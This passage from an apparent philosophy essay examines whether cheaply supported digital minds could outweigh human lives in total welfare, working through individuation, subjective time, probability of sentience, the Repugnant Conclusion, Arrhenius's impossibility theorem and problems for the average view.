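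Shiller chooses to count each virtual friend separately because he is interested in the roles that digital minds play for their users. This makes sense for forecasting demand, but it doesn't show that each friend has welfare of its own. He also considers counting individuals by their hardware, but the same hardware can run several models, and people can move or copy a model from one machine to another. He cites recent work by the philosophers David Chalmers and Christopher Register on the difficulty of telling artificial moral patients apart. (A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake.)

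Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many chats. Even if the computation behind one chat would produce consciousness when run alone, it isn't clear what happens when a chip mixes it with others. Under Bostrom's test, the chats behave like independent computations, because changing one user's message would normally leave the replies to other users unchanged. But they share hardware, unlike the two insulated computers in Bostrom's example.

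How much this matters depends on the axiology. Suppose each of the 100,000 conversations contains 1 unit of welfare. Total welfare is 100,000 whether we treat them as separate minds or as parts of a single mind. Average welfare is 1 if they are separate minds, but 100,000 if they are all part of one. We therefore can't use the average view to rank the outcome until we decide where one individual ends and another begins. Copies raise the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person copied.

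The total view avoids the problem only if welfare consists of experiences that add up to the same total however we group them into minds. Some goods, such as a long friendship or a difficult achievement, may need a single individual who lasts long enough to have them. A ten-minute conversation might include some pleasure but be too short for these goods.

### Subjective time and clock time

Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014 that when the length of an experience matters morally, we should measure it in subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it. Shulman and Bostrom apply this principle, so if a digital mind lived through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year,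 they would count 1,000 years of welfare.

Faster minds may not make the cost argument much stronger, because speed also costs money. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice as much hardware, until speeds are well above human. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster would then use about 1,000 times as much energy in a calendar year, but about the same amount per subjective year. If we measure welfare in subjective time, speed makes little difference to how much welfare a given amount of energy supports.

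If clock time is the right measure of welfare, and slowing a mind down cut its power use in proportion, the most efficient policy would be to run minds as slowly as possible. A mind needing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws about 1,000 watts at human speed on current chips. Slowed by a factor of 1,000, it would draw 1 watt, and one person's share of primary energy could support 2,300 such minds instead of 2.3. Each would experience less than nine hours in a calendar year, but would be counted as having a full year of welfare.

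Despite such cases, Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that subjective time is not the right measure. He first distinguishes how long people believe an experience lasts from how long it feels. If someone is in pain for six minutes but believes it was only five, the mistaken belief doesn't make the pain any less bad. For subjective time to matter, something about the experience itself must make it longer in the relevant sense, and Mogensen considers two theories of what that might be.

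People in car crashes often report that everything moved in slow motion, and one theory is that time may seem to slow down because their thoughts are racing. Mogensen agrees that this could explain the feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because other thoughts pass more quickly alongside it. Faster thinking might change how intense the pain is, but that is a separate effect.

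The other theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Some evidence suggests that human perception works this way. But Mogensen thinks a mind with continuous experience is also possible, and we couldn't measure its pain by counting frames. He therefore looks for some other reason why more frames would make a pain worse.

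The most general reason he finds is that there might be unconscious gaps between the frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, filling all the gaps with extra frames would multiply the time spent in pain by 1 + y/x. If frames and gaps were equally long, for example, the pain could at most double. A millionfold increase would be possible only if people were conscious for about a millionth of their waking lives. The extra frames would also make the pain worse by filling more clock time with it, which would not show that subjective time matters in itself.

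Mogensen also discusses the thought experiment that he thinks most persuades people that subjective time matters. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times, at different speeds. One simulation finishes within an hour and another takes decades, but they all feel the same from the inside. It seems natural to conclude that they contain the same amount of welfare.

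He replies that we can't assume experiences are equally good or bad whenever the subject can't tell them apart. For example, someone with one minute of pain and a false memory of five earlier minutes can't, in a sense, distinguish this from six minutes of pain. He also points out that even if all of Simone's simulated lives contain the same welfare, subjective time might not be the reason. Her welfare could depend on something else the lives share, such as the computations that produce her experiences.

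This last possibility would leave the cost argument almost unchanged. If the same computations always produce the same welfare, speed doesn't affect the welfare of a simulated life, just as on the subjective-time view. The argument changes only if clock time matters. Mogensen finds that more plausible than it first appears but doesn't offer a positive case for it. Without one, the slow-motion example seems a good reason to keep measuring digital lives by what happens in them.

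### How welfare depends on size

Digital minds could also range from systems simpler than an insect to ones that do more computing than all of humanity. Suppose that a mind with cost c has welfare cᵃ, where a is a fixed number. A budget B buys B / c such minds, so their total welfare is:

(B / c) × cᵃ = B × cᵃ⁻¹

If a is less than 1, welfare grows more slowly than cost, so the smallest minds give the most welfare per unit of cost. If a is more than 1, the largest minds give the most. The table shows the results for a budget of 10,000.

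| Minds bought | Total welfare if a = 0.5 | Total welfare if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 minds of cost 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 minds of cost 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

We wouldn't choose minds of human size in either case, unless that happened to be the smallest or largest size available. Human size would be best only if welfare grew faster than cost up to about our level and more slowly after that. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, although it might be less surprising on theories that define welfare in terms of human experience or human nature.

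They add that the human brain's structure is probably not ideal either. A designer could presumably leave out much of the visual cortex, like the cerebellum, since blind people are no less aware than sighted people.

If a were less than 1, a minimum size for having any welfare would stop the best size from shrinking toward zero, and the best minds would be those just above the minimum. But the minimum is unlikely to be at the human level if smaller-brained animals have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, once made precise enough to apply to computers, seem to allow extremely simple systems to qualify as conscious.

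If a mind's welfare is proportional to its computation raised to some power a, the value of a can affect the result more than most of the other numbers in the argument. A mind the size of Llama-2 7B would need about 1/700 as much computation as a brain-sized one. If both have welfare, spending the same resources on the small minds gives about 27 times as much welfare when a = 0.5, but only about 1/27 as much when a = 1.5. Nobody knows the value of a, or whether welfare follows such a simple rule.

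### Sebo's Rebugnant Conclusion

The small-mind case resembles a problem about insects in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023). Sebo derives the problem from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Sebo starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each, then repeatedly doubles the population, each time taking away one unit per person. This increases total pleasure, but the process ends with a vast population whose members have one unit each.

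Sebo puts ants in place of the people who have one unit each. If a large enough ant population would contain more pleasure than a human one, utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants instead, all else being equal. He calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Sebo imagines a future civilization that spreads through space by building solar-powered networks of artificial minds. Each artificial mind might have less capacity for welfare than a biological one and be less likely to be sentient (able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences), but their numbers could more than make up for both.

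Sebo would rather accept the conclusion in theory than give up utilitarianism. In practice, he thinks there are good reasons not to start replacing large animals with insects. We don't know how to make sure insects have good lives, and the long-term future may depend on what happens to humanity in the meantime. It might be easier to work out how to give digital minds good lives, since people would design them.

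Kent's work suggests another way to resist the conclusion. If lives barely worth living are all drab in the same way, replication inferiority makes each extra one worth less. He asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's. The same doubt would apply to a huge population of small, simple digital minds.

### Multiplying by the probability of sentience

We also have to decide what to do when we don't know whether a system is sentient. The standard approach is to multiply the welfare it would have if sentient by the probability that it is. Let p be that probability, R the cost ratio, and w the welfare of each digital life if sentient. If a human life has welfare 50, the digital minds have at least as much expected welfare as the human they replace when:

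p × R × w ≥ 50

With a cost ratio of 120 and w = 50, this happens when p is at least 1/120, or about 0.8%. The required probability rises to 42% if w = 1. It is 43% if w = 50 but the cost ratio is only 2.3, the central estimate for current chips measured against a person's share of primary energy.

Given these numbers, it matters which probability we are estimating. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad, who co-wrote the *Futures with Digital Minds* survey, puts the probability that AI moral patients are possible at about 70%. That doesn't give any particular AI system a 70% chance of being one. But if that estimate is right, a system needs only about a 1.2% chance of being sentient, supposing that AI sentience is possible, to reach 0.8% overall.

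Unlike most authors, Saad defines a digital mind as a system that is likely enough to be a moral patient to deserve some precautionary concern. He compares it to a person in a coma who may or may not still be able to suffer. It would be wrong to inject that person with a drug that would cause agony if they can suffer. This is a strong argument for being careful with existing AI systems, but it doesn't show that we should create more systems whenever they might be sentient.

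Options with equal expected welfare can also differ in risk. If 120,000 digital minds have the same design, probably either all of them are sentient or none are. If the probability that they are sentient is 1/120, replacing 1,000 humans with them would most likely leave nobody with any welfare, with a small chance of producing 120 times as much welfare as the humans would have had. Someone could accept that the expected welfare is equal and still prefer the humans because that outcome is more certain.

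Expected welfare also depends on whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad. If digital minds would, if sentient, be as likely to have good lives as equally bad ones, their expected welfare is zero, no matter how many there are or how likely they are to be sentient.

### Whether tiny probabilities should dominate

Many people object to letting very small probabilities decide what we should do. A well-known example is Pascal's mugging, which Sebo credits to Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to pay back a larger sum tomorrow. You don't believe it, so the stranger keeps raising the offer. If your confidence falls more slowly than the promised sum rises, handing over the money eventually has the higher expected payoff, even though you are almost certain to lose it.

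Sebo calls a similar case "Pascal's bugging". Microbes are extremely unlikely to be sentient, and they would have very little welfare if they were, but there are so many of them that their expected welfare might still exceed that of all larger animals. If this conclusion seems absurd, we might also doubt the argument for creating systems that have only a small chance of being digital minds.

At a cost ratio of 120, the objection isn't very strong, because 0.8% is not a tiny probability. People routinely take precautions against less likely events. The objection is much more relevant to the populations that might exist in space. Bostrom estimates that each star could support 10²⁵ digital minds or 10¹⁰ biological humans. Assuming equal welfare per sentient mind, the digital population has more expected welfare if the probability that digital minds are sentient is above 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody has evidence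 precise enough to tell whether the probability is above or below that.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but it's hard to say where the cutoff should be or which possibilities to group together before applying it. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and there are 1,000 kinds of AI system, each with a one in two million chance of being sentient. We would ignore every kind if we considered each separately, but if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one kind is sentient is about one in 2,000.

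Sebo accepts the conclusion in principle. He thinks our intuitions about microbes are unreliable, since we would probably find the conclusion absurd even if it were true. He is more open to the reply that microbes have too little expected welfare to outweigh larger animals. He also allows that we might set microbes aside if we neither knew how to help them nor had the power to, but thinks their numbers could still matter if we have even a little of both knowledge and power.

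If a small AI model needs fewer resources partly because it lacks features that sentience may require, it is also less likely to be sentient, which lowers its expected welfare. With a = 0.5, models the size of Llama-2 7B would give 27 times as much welfare as brain-sized minds for the same resources if both were sentient. But they would give less expected welfare if they were less than 1/27 as likely to be sentient, for example if the probabilities were 0.1% for the small models and 10% for the brain-sized minds.

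## The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, the 120-to-1 choice depends only on how well the digital minds would live. The 120,000 digital minds match the humans' total of 50,000 when each has a welfare w of 50/120, or about 0.42. If w is higher, creating 120 digital minds instead of one human raises the total, so the best population is entirely digital. If w is lower, the best population is entirely human.

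The break-even welfare for each digital life is 50 divided by the cost ratio. The central estimate of that ratio, which compares current chips with a person's share of primary energy, is 2.3, so each digital life would need a welfare of about 22. At a ratio of 10,000, it would need 0.005.

A large population also magnifies any mistake about the neutral level. Suppose digital lives seem to have a welfare of 0.6 each, for a total of 72,000 against 50,000 for the humans, but we have set the zero half a point too low. Correcting this takes 60,000 off the digital total and 500 off the human one, leaving 12,000 for the digital minds and 49,500 for the humans. The error is enough to reverse the ranking, though it would hardly matter in judging any single human life.

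### From imagined worlds to a budget

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion says that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit did not require that there be enough resources to support the larger population.

Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) compares world A, which has one million people at welfare 100, with world Z, which has 100 million at welfare 3 and so three times the total welfare. If everyone in Z were human, Z would normally need far more resources than A. But suppose Z's members were digital minds, and supporting a human took 120 times the resources of supporting one of them. The resources for A would then support 120 million digital minds, more than the 100 million in Z, so someone with those resources would have to choose between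 the two worlds.

This weakens one common defense of the total view. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues) reports the argument that theories implying the conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population could probably never exist. Cheap digital minds would make some of these populations possible, but not all. If supporting one human costs as much as supporting 120 digital minds, digital minds at welfare 0.1 would have a lower total than humans at 50 on the same budget. For their total to be higher, the ratio would have to exceed 500.

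### Whether the total view favors poor lives

So far each digital life has had a fixed welfare. But whoever runs the minds could also spend more on each one and create fewer of them. To find the best population on the total view, let B be the budget, x the resources each individual gets, and w(x) the welfare those resources provide. The budget supports B / x individuals, so we want the x that maximizes:

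(B / x) × w(x)

At the maximum, w(x) = x × w′(x), where w′(x) is the extra welfare from giving the same individual one more unit of resources. This means we should improve each life until another unit adds only as much welfare as the average unit already spent on it. After that, creating another life is the better use of resources.

Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's resources adds the same amount of welfare. If s is the amount of resources that gives neutral welfare, this means w(x) = ln(x / s). Then w′(x) = 1 / x, so the right-hand side of the condition is always 1. The best x is therefore e × s, or about 2.72 × s, and each individual has a welfare of 1. The table shows the totals for a budget of 1,000 × s.

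| Resources per individual | Individuals | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5s | 667 | 0.41 | 270 |
| 2.72s | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| 10s | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100s | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |

Crowding in as many lives as possible is the worst policy in the table, because everyone in that population has zero welfare. Total welfare is highest when each individual has a welfare of 1, whatever s is. If minds become cheaper to support and s falls by a factor of 120, the same budget supports about 44,000 individuals instead of 368, each still with a welfare of 1.

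These lives are still modest. Someone with 100 times the neutral amount has a welfare of 4.61. If we rescaled welfare to put that person at 50, people in the best population would be at about 11. The total view favors a larger population over a richer one, but in this model the lives in the best population are well above barely worth living.

### When cheapness does lead to worse lives

The logarithm isn't essential to this result. It holds whenever welfare depends only on the ratio of x to s and the curve has a best point, because a cheaper mind then has the same best ratio. What matters more is that staying at the neutral level costs something. Suppose instead that welfare is the square root of x, so that even the smallest amount of resources makes life worth living. Total welfare is then B / √x, which keeps rising as x shrinks. However many individuals we have, it would be better to have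 more with less each. (The same thing happened with small minds when welfare grew more slowly than cost.)

The result also assumes that minds needing fewer resources benefit from them as much as other minds do. Suppose a less demanding design has welfare a × ln(x / s), where a is below 1. Total welfare is still highest at x = e × s, but each individual has a welfare of only a. If this design needs 120 times fewer resources to reach neutral welfare, it produces a larger total than the original whenever a is more than 1/120. At a = 0.01, the total view would favor a vast number of lives at welfare 0.01. The total view can therefore favor designing minds that are incapable of living well, even though it gives no reason to keep a capable mind in poverty.

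Two other changes to the model affect quality in opposite directions. Suppose creating each mind costs k, perhaps for a separate brain scan, and each mind produces y through its work. Each individual then uses up x + k − y of the budget, and the best welfare per individual is:

w = 1 + (k − y) / x

Setup costs favor fewer, better lives. If they stay fixed, lower running costs raise the welfare per life that maximizes total welfare. When the setup cost k is 10 times the running cost s, that welfare level is about 2.2. If s then falls by a factor of 120 while k stays the same, it rises to about 5.6.

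Productive work has the opposite effect. If each mind produces 0.9s, the best welfare falls to about 0.4. As output per mind approaches s, the best welfare approaches zero, because another mind takes almost nothing from the others. Once each mind produces at least s, adding more always raises the total, so there is no best population until some other resource runs out. If that resource is energy, and work cannot produce more of it, the original result applies again.

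Economists have studied this problem as "optimum population." In the 1950s, James Meade stated the general condition for the total view, which is that population should grow until an extra person's welfare equals the welfare others give up to support that person. The formula above is a special case of this condition. Partha Dasgupta, who also worked on optimum population, later objected to choosing a population as though nobody existed yet. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, report that he called this the "Genesis problem" and dismissed it as the wrong problem because people already exist.

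Both the worked example and the derivation are Genesis problems. We can use them to work out which population would be best, but not what we may do to existing people to get it.

### Why cheap lives might also be very good

The model assumes that producing welfare takes resources. Shulman and Bostrom argue that good design could provide much of it without extra resources. Evolution shaped human feelings to help our ancestors reproduce, not to make us happy. How much we enjoy food depends on how hungry we are, most other pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and the pleasure of high status requires somebody else to have less of it. Digital minds need not have these limits. We might give humans some of the same advantages, but that could require brain surgery or drugs, and a radical change might destroy someone's identity, which isn't a risk when creating a new mind.

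Shulman and Bostrom suggest more tentatively that digital minds could have stronger pleasures than any human. A few moments in a fire could end our ancestors' chances of reproducing, but no single meal could improve those chances nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, whereas they suggest a designer could make pleasures just as intense. This explains why human pleasure might be weak, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a mind with stronger pleasures.

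Shulman and Bostrom say that digital minds could also have more of the goods on an objective list. A mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and never do anything wrong. It could sustain more and deeper friendships than a human can, or pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation. Some of these goods may require substantial resources, since understanding another person or planning a long project takes memory and computation. The case that digital minds could have high welfare using few resources therefore seems strongest if welfare is pleasure, because a change in design might increase pleasure without requiring a larger mind.

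### A mind that wants only a button pressed

If welfare consists in getting what you want, producing it could take even fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we could create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. Once somebody pressed the button, a mind with only that desire would have everything it wanted, but it is unclear whether it would have a good life.

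A hedonist would ask whether it enjoys anything, and nothing in the description suggests that it does. On an objective-list theory, its life contains almost none of the things that make a life go well. It seems to be doing as well as possible only on a simple desire theory. Some desire theorists would disagree, because they think satisfying a desire merely prevents frustration and leaves us no better off than if we had never had the desire.

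We also need to know how much welfare the satisfied desire provides. Standard decision theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying every number in the button mind's utility function by a million wouldn't change any of its choices, so we can't tell from its behavior whether pressing the button is worth 50 or 0.00005. If we gave every agent equal weight, a digital thermostat might count as much as a psychologically complex mind, as Shulman and Bostrom note.

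Another approach counts only certain desires. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Wanting a button pressed seems no more reasonable. Others count a desire only if its owner endorses having it, or if it comes with other psychological features, such as joy at getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could meet these requirements by giving digital minds humanlike desires for love, knowledge and achievement, then satisfying those desires in virtual reality.

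That is a much better candidate for a good life, but it needs other minds to love and a world to learn about, which add to its cost. A mind that wants only a button pressed is so cheap to support largely because it lacks most of what might make its life worth living.

### Huemer's argument for accepting the conclusion

Someone who holds the total view could follow Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions and spend a whole budget on excellent lives, but the total view would still imply that Z is better than A. Huemer accepts that Z is better. He argues for it without assuming the total view, using a third world, A+, that he ranks between the other two.

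| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

Everyone in A is slightly better off in A+, and the 99 million extra people all have lives worth living, so Huemer concludes that A+ is better than A. Z has the same number of people as A+, but more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality, so he concludes that Z is better than A+. Together, these conclusions imply that Z is better than A.

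To reject this conclusion, we have to reject one of the steps. Rejecting the first step means saying that A+ is no better than A, even though everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer A+. Rejecting the second seems to require thinking that equality can make things worse. The last step assumes that "better than" is transitive, which Huemer defends with a money-pump argument. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap and end up back where they started, with less money.

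In *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö also defends the conclusion through a series of improvements. In some steps, the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose, until everyone is equally happy.

Digital minds fit the step from A to A+ quite well because, if they produce more than they use, adding them could leave a million humans slightly better off. But the step from A+ to Z would then lower each human's welfare from 101 to 3. Huemer's argument is about which world is better, so it doesn't follow that anyone may take so much from the humans to bring Z about.

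### Whether we can trust the sense of repugnance

Huemer thinks several biases explain why Z seems worse than A. One is that we tend to imagine living in each world and prefer the one where we would be happier, which overlooks the 99 million people who would exist only in Z. Huemer reports that Tännsjö suggested comparing a guaranteed life in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of never existing. In the 120-to-1 example, the choice is between a guaranteed life at welfare 0.42 and a 1 in 120 chance of a life at 50. These have the same expected welfare, and it is much less obvious which is better.

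We are also bad at imagining large numbers and at adding up small ones. In Huemer's example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after being folded in half fifty times, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Parfit (2016) replied that we don't need to imagine a huge population to understand the claim that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent ones.

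The example of cheap digital minds gives Parfit's side some support. Many people would prefer one excellent life to 120 lives at a welfare of 0.5. Since 120 individuals are fairly easy to imagine, difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain why people find the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept.

Huemer's remaining explanation is more convincing for digital minds. We can easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2, because judging a life means weighing very different goods and bads against each other. *Population Ethics* notes that a well-known example of a life barely worth living, with nothing good in it but "muzak and potatoes", might not be worth living at all. The life of an unfamiliar kind of mind would be even harder to judge. With 120,000 minds, that mistake would make a total of −120,000 look like 240,000. If we feel reluctant to create lives that cost little to support and are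 supposedly just above zero, we may be sensibly doubting that they are above zero.

Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by denying that enough small goods can always add up to a great one. Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes an outcome worse even if people gain a great deal overall. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya. It would be strange, he argues, if at some point in the series no amount of the lesser music could make up for losing a little of the better.

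Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels also think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as a long enough period of intense pleasure. They avoid drawing a sharp line by denying that "better than" is transitive. Huemer replies that a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. He suspects that people's intuitions change when the ecstasy lasts fifty years because nobody can picture how much mild pleasure would outweigh it.

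### Whether every theory has a similar problem

Spears and Budolfson argue that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion isn't a reason to choose one theory over another, because all plausible theories imply something like it. Every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died, but philosophers usually compare two populations as if nobody else existed. Once we include these unaffected people, even the average view can favor lives barely worth living over excellent ones.

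In one of their examples, ten people have a welfare of −10 whatever we do. We can add either ten people at welfare 9 or 10,000 people at welfare 0.000001. The first option brings the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, so the average view favors adding the 10,000. The total view favors adding the ten at welfare 9, because total welfare is then −10 rather than −99.99.

Spears and Budolfson prove that some theories sometimes favor creating people with terrible lives, along with many people whose lives are barely worth living, over creating people with wonderful lives. The result holds for all theories on which a bounded change to a small enough part of a large population makes little difference to how populations rank, given either of two modest assumptions about lives worth living. To cover most other theories, Spears and Budolfson also let tiny benefits to existing people replace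 the extra lives.

This shows that no plausible theory avoids every such case, but theories can still differ in how likely they are to recommend cheap lives with low welfare. In the 120-to-1 example, if nobody else exists and the digital minds have a welfare of 1, the average view favors the humans and the total view favors the digital minds. For someone deciding how to spend a budget, this difference matters more than the fact that the average view would favor the low-welfare lives in some other situation.

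Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists that includes Tännsjö, Spears, Budolfson and Sebo, agree on the more limited claim that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also deny that the conflict between plausible principles is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They take no joint position on whether the conclusion is true, or even whether avoiding it would be an advantage.

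Some philosophers think our intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion are unreliable, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. The second doubt would also affect the argument from the low cost of digital minds, since we can't add up the value of digital lives without a neutral level of wellbeing, above which a life is worth living.

### Arrhenius's impossibility result

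The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that the problem goes deeper than any one theory. He proved that certain principles, each of which seems hard to deny, cannot all be true. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one of the simplest versions, which uses four principles:

- **Quality:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
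- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal, at any chosen level above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is better.

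Huemer's worlds show why these principles conflict. Suppose A, with a million people at 100, is excellent enough to satisfy the quality principle, and that a welfare of 3 counts as very low. Then A is at least as good as Z. By dominance addition, A+ is at least as good as A. Now consider a world Y with 100 million people at welfare 2. If 99 million badly off people are enough for inequality aversion to apply, Y is at least as good as A+. (If not, we can make A+, Y and Z bigger.) Z is better than Y by egalitarian dominance, because everyone has 3 instead of 2. Z is therefore better than A, which contradicts the quality principle.

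So Z is better than Y, Y is at least as good as A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as Z. By transitivity, Z is better than itself, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts transitivity must therefore reject at least one of the four principles. The total view rejects the quality principle, because a large enough population of poor lives has a higher total than any given population of excellent ones.

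Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, but accepting it doesn't avoid all of Arrhenius's impossibility results. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with one closer to avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion says that a population with many terrible lives and a sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living would be better than a population of excellent lives.

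The 120-to-1 budget is large enough to produce such a case. It could support 1,000 digital minds at −100 and 119,000 at 1.5, for a total of 78,500, compared with 50,000 for 1,000 humans who all live well. The total view therefore ranks the digital population higher, even though 1,000 of its members live in misery. Many people who could accept a world of slightly good lives would find this much harder to accept.

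Eckersley suggests treating the conflict as a reason for uncertainty rather than rejecting one of the principles. We could say that some pairs of populations are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity.

For example, we could be unsure both whether A is at least as good as Z and whether A+ is at least as good as A. We would still know that Z is better than A+, so Z would be the better outcome if the extra 99 million people were going to exist anyway. But we couldn't say whether it would be better to create them.

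## Average, variable-value and critical-level views

Suppose we spend half the budget from the worked example on humans and half on digital minds. At 120 digital minds for each human, it supports 500 humans with a welfare of 50 and 60,000 digital minds with a welfare of w. The average is:

(500 × 50 + 60,000 × w) / 60,500

If w is 40, the average is about 40.1. A population of 1,000 humans would average 50, so on the average view it is worse to create the digital minds. If w is 60, the average rises to about 59.9, and the humans now lower it, since an entirely digital population would average 60.

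On the average view, the break-even welfare for digital minds is 50, the same as the humans' welfare, however little a digital mind costs. On the total view, it is 0.42 at this cost ratio and falls as digital minds get cheaper. Low cost alone is therefore no reason to create digital minds on the average view.

But their low cost does mean that digital minds almost entirely determine the average, because they make up 99% of the mixed population. Raising every human's welfare by 10 points would add less than 0.1 to the average, while doing the same for the digital minds would add 9.9. If w is 40, spending just a tenth of the budget on digital minds lowers the average from 50 to 40.7, and spending the rest on them lowers it by only another 0.7. So on the average view, the reason to resist adding digital minds is strong at first but becomes very weak once there are many of them.

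If we can also choose how much to spend on each mind, the average view favors a very small population. In the logarithmic model used for the total view, giving the entire budget to one individual produces the highest average. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls this the Minimalism objection and imagines a world with only one person at a time, who lives happily and clones herself on her deathbed. A single digital mind running on all the world's computers would be similar. Grill suggests that we may dislike such a world because it lacks the culture and diversity that a larger population would help to create, not because it contains too little welfare.

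### When bad lives beat good ones

If N individuals have an average welfare of a, and we add m individuals with a welfare of w, the average changes by:

m(w − a) / (N + m)

Suppose 1,000 humans, each with a welfare of 50, already exist. Adding 10 digital minds at −10 lowers the average by 0.594. Adding 64 at 40 lowers it by 0.602. The average view therefore ranks creating 10 minds whose lives are worse than nothing above creating 64 whose lives are nearly as good as the humans'. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

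The example is more relevant because 64 digital minds need only about half the resources of one human. With the resources needed to support 1,000 humans, we could create 120,000 minds at welfare level 40. The average view implies that it would be better to create 198 minds at −10.

On the average view, adding bad lives can be an improvement if the average is already negative. A company that runs 1,000 digital minds at a welfare level of −20 could raise the average to −15 by creating another 1,000 at −10. This would add 1,000 lives not worth living and make nobody better off.

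### Deleted minds and ancient Egyptians

The average also depends on people we cannot affect. Jeff McMahan raised this problem in 1981, and Parfit later gave the best-known version. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, they raise the average, so a child born today is more likely to fall below it. Research in Egyptology would then be relevant to whether it is good to have a child, which seems absurd.

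Digital minds would make the problem worse, because an enormous number of them could live and disappear without many people noticing. Suppose we are thinking of creating a digital mind with a welfare of 40, and believe the only other individuals who ever lived are 1,000 humans at 50. We would expect the new mind to lower the average. We then find old computer records showing that a company once ran a million digital minds at 10 and deleted them. The average was really about 10, so the new mind would raise it, even though nothing about that mind or anyone now alive has changed.

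Even if we have the records, we might not know whether the deleted systems were sentient. To decide whether creating a digital mind in 2100 would be good, someone who holds the average view might need to know whether the chatbots of the 2020s had any welfare.

### Tarsney's argument from solipsism

An act that barely changes average welfare in a huge population could change it a great deal if hardly anyone else existed. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, argues that the average view therefore recommends selfishness. His argument relies on the hypothesis of solipsism, which says that I am the only individual who exists and have imagined everyone else.

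In Tarsney's example, Ava wants to maximize expected average welfare and thinks the probability of solipsism is one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 others 1,000 units each. If the others are real, she believes the world has 10¹⁸ individuals in total, most of them animals that lived long ago.

| Ava's choice | Rise in average if others are real | Rise in average if solipsism is true | Expected rise |
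|---|---|---|---|
| Help the others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Ava is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times more good than helping herself, but helping herself has about 1,000 times the expected value.

Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give solipsism a probability lower than one in a billion. He argues that we should allow at least a 10% chance that our basic picture of reality is wrong. At least a tenth of that 10% should go to alternatives philosophers have already thought of, and solipsism is not vastly less plausible than the others.

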